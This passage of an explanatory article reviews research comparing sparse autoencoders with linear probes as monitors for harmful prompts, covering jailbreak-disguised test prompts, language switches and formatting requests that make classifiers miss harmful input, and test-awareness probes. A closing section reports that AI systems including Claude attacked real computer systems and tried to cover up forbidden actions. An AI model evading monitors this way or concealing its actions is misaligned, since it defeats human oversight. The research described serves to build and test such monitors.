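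The team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs, at first mainly trying to make their reconstructions more accurate. Nanda, who leads the team, doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year, because it was unclear how much a smaller reconstruction error helped in practice. The researchers therefore looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about, and compared SAEs with a strong simple method on it. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help detect deception, they should already be competitive on an easier task.

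### Harmful requests in disguise

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. A linear probe has a weight for every dimension of the activation vector, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that combines only a few SAE features, each with a clear meaning, should be less likely to do so.

The probes had to judge whether a user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model complied. To make this harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also put some harmful text inside innocent instructions, such as a request to count its words. The unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used other disguises:

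| | Training | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | Requests that only sound toxic; internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, mostly role-play | Two others |
| Innocent instructions | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms |

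The researchers trained the probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They used the same score as AxBench's detection test, the probability that a harmful prompt ranks above a harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

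The SAEs may have done worse than the simple probes because they had not been trained on the chat model's own replies. Smith and colleagues therefore trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

The linear probe scored 0.999, so the test left SAEs almost no room to do better. It also covered only one concept in one model. The score doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise, which matters a lot when harmful messages are rare. If one message in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 100 harmless messages for every harmful one. Still, the result is encouraging for probes, which add little computation to running the model. Smith and colleagues expected that developers could already use them to monitor the most advanced models.

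### Why a probe can win

An SAE learns to split activations into features without labels for the concepts researchers will later look for, so its features can miss a concept that a probe learns directly from labelled examples.

Smith and colleagues measured how much information the SAE discarded by training linear probes on its reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe ranked about 5% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 0.1% for a probe trained on the original activations.

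The earlier three-feature dictionary shows how such a loss can happen. Its directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and it represents both (2, 0) and (2, 0.3) as the first feature at strength 2. If harmless requests produce (2, 0) and harmful ones produce (2, 0.3), a probe given only the feature strengths can't distinguish them, but a linear probe on the neuron activations can, by using the second neuron.

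An SAE can also split a concept into several features. Suppose harmful requests are spread evenly over 20 subjects, and each subject has its own feature that is never active on harmless requests. Each feature detects 5% of the harmful requests and scores 0.525, barely better than guessing. All 20 together score 1.0, but they miss a harmful request on a new subject. If the 20 features' directions share a component, a linear probe can learn it and may recognise harmful requests on the new subject too. This would explain why the combination of 20 features worked on familiar prompts but transferred badly.

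Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. The dictionary might lack some of the relevant concepts or have learned them badly, which better training could fix. Fitting a sparse probe might also select features for accidental patterns as readily as features for harm. The most worrying possibility for SAEs is that the model doesn't represent "harmful intent" as a simple combination of a few concepts. If so, even a perfect dictionary would be awkward to use as a monitor, though it would then be surprising that a linear probe works so well.

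### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two results aren't fully independent. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan and whether a tweet expresses happiness. They ran most of the experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

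For each task, the researchers found the SAE features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, then trained a classifier on the top 16 or the top 128.

The researchers simulated the choice that a practitioner faces, because testing many SAEs and reporting the best one would have exaggerated the value of SAEs. For each task, they trained five ordinary kinds of probe, picked the one that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the candidates. If SAEs are a useful addition, the average test score should rise.

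With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit in such easy conditions, so they made the tasks harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, or made one answer as rare as 5% of the data. SAE probes still didn't meaningfully improve the average score. In other tests, the researchers gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label, or changed the kind of text between training and testing. Validation data would have been misleading in these tests, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The linear probe did better on average in both cases.

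In one of the failures, an SAE feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 at detecting it in English sentences but 0.64 in French translations. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it depended on the language. A monitor built on a feature for some dangerous subject could fail in the same way if a user switched languages.

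Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant features caused the drop in scores on unfamiliar text. They had a language model rank the eight features in an SAE probe by relevance, based on the features' descriptions, and then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the score on unfamiliar text by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment, far less than the scores had fallen when the text changed. Newer SAEs may not solve the problem either, since performance improved only slightly across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and the trend was not statistically significant.

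The study used probing as a stand-in for general usefulness. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help only a little with probing, so poor probing results don't prove the dictionaries are wrong.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had reported a better result for SAEs in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons, some using SAE features and others using raw activations. They trained both kinds on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other sets of prompts.

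The autoencoder features worked best with max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. With this method, they matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on the synthetic prompts. Their clearest advantage was on prompts in other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or in encodings such as base64, where they scored 0.96 compared with 0.90 for raw activations. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people, which are probably closest to real use.

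Bricken and colleagues called raw activations a strong baseline that might be preferable when accuracy matters most. The dictionaries also needed extra biology text in their training data, up to 90% of the mixture for the one that scored 0.96, which removes some of the convenience of having one dictionary for every purpose. The researchers also found that a classifier trained only on the dictionary's reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the features. They didn't investigate why, but the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct evidently contains a lot of information about whether a prompt is harmful.

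Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the comparison had been too easy on the features. Max-pooling suits features, because each one is supposed to mean something by itself. It suits raw activations badly, because the individual dimensions of the residual stream have no particular meaning, and taking the maximum of each one mixes numbers from unrelated tokens. They therefore built a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to:

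score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), with aₜ = softmax(q · xₜ).

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token *t*. Training adjusts both the vector v, which is an ordinary linear probe, and q, which determines the weight aₜ of each token.

When SAE probes and ordinary probes both used only the last token, SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the SAE probes across the whole prompt raised this to 19.6% against the same last-token baseline, but the share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they had wanted SAEs to win, but that promising results had repeatedly "tricked" them until they found a strong baseline.

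The DeepMind researchers did not have Anthropic's data, so they couldn't check whether a better baseline would also have removed the SAE features' advantage on translated and encoded prompts. That advantage remains the best evidence for monitoring with SAE features. It conflicts with the living-room result, but the two experiments used different models and dictionaries. A dictionary trained on a lot of biology text may well have learned more general features for biology than an all-purpose dictionary learned for living rooms.

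### Finding flaws in the data

A better argument for SAEs from the same studies is that they can draw attention to something nobody thought to check. While preparing the harmful-intent test, Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE features best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. One of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. This also helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

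Bricken and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in their bioweapons data. Their classifier, trained on SAE features, treated requests for academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless. To confirm the weakness, they added each of three formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts. Both this classifier and the one trained on raw activations misclassified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless, so the researchers had used SAE features to find a fault in a classifier that contained no SAE. When they looked for weaknesses using raw activations instead, they found polite closing phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which had much less effect.

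Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. In a dataset of human and AI writing, they noticed from a punctuation feature that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature often differed from the official labels and often seemed to be correct. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature matched the vote more often than a linear probe or a probe on 128 features did, probably because the two probes had learned from the wrong labels, though language models may also make some of the same mistakes about grammar.

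However, Kantamneni and colleagues showed that they could have found both problems without an SAE. A linear probe also picked out mislabelled sentences in CoLA. When they applied the probe for AI writing to 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation, which would also have revealed the shortcut. These checks slightly favour probes, because the researchers already knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues weren't sure that they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone. They also pointed out that such discoveries concern the data as much as the model, so researchers could use an SAE on a small model to check data intended for a larger one.

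Nanda considers SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations that researchers had not expected, but says that they lost to probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The evidence for those losses is much stronger, since it comes from systematic comparisons such as AxBench and the tests on 113 datasets. The evidence that SAEs help researchers discover the unexpected comes mostly from individual cases, and AuditBench, which tested discovery systematically, found little benefit from them. SAEs may still be valuable for discovery, which is hard to measure, but their supporters can't show how often they help.

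### Google DeepMind turns to simpler methods

Smith and colleagues changed course partly because of other research. They cited a study in which SAEs were worse than other methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons from a model, work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAEs, and AxBench. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs.

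The DeepMind team still saw a use for SAEs in investigating puzzling behaviour. It recommended that further research focus on known faults, such as the tendency of a specific feature to absorb cases that belong to a general one, rather than on better reconstruction scores. The team moved its own work towards model diffing, models with planted deception, and models that reason before they answer.

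In December 2025 the team generalised from this experience in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Smith, Nanda and others recommend that researchers start with a safety goal and choose a task on current models that measures progress towards it. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and use complicated ones only when those fail. They can still follow their curiosity, but should stop after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and look for a task that tests what they think they have learned.

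Under this approach, the team would probably have started comparing SAEs with probes much sooner. The team acknowledges that the approach has a risk of its own, because a method can do well on the chosen task and fail at the real goal. Their example is a lie detector that catches only models that openly write about lying. It would score very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically. The harmful-intent test may have a milder version of this problem, since real attackers will disguise their requests in ways that no dataset includes.

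Google DeepMind continued to supply dictionaries to others, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models. This is consistent with the team's view that SAEs are worth having but should not take up most of its research time, especially as few outside groups could afford to train them on this scale.

### Anthropic's monitors

Anthropic used SAEs in its audits for longer, alongside simpler tools. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, it used SAE features to search training transcripts and a linear probe to measure test awareness. According to Astral Codex Ten, the probe indicated that the model recognised a test in 8% to 17% of cases. A probe suited this task because Anthropic already knew which concept it wanted to detect.

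In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English without anyone having to choose a concept first. Kantamneni, who had co-led the study of 113 datasets, was one of the lead authors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents with this tool did better than agents with other methods on a benchmark for investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The agents could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. With a written explanation, an auditor also doesn't have to guess what a list of features means, which had been a problem in AuditBench.

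The drawback is that training rewards the descriptions for accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training anyway. They also checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with other methods, which a monitor can't do for every conversation.

By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team was also working on present-day safety. According to Lindsey, its main aims are to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" and which details of the situation had influenced them.

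Lindsey also thinks it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because models' written reasoning may come to reveal less about what they are doing.
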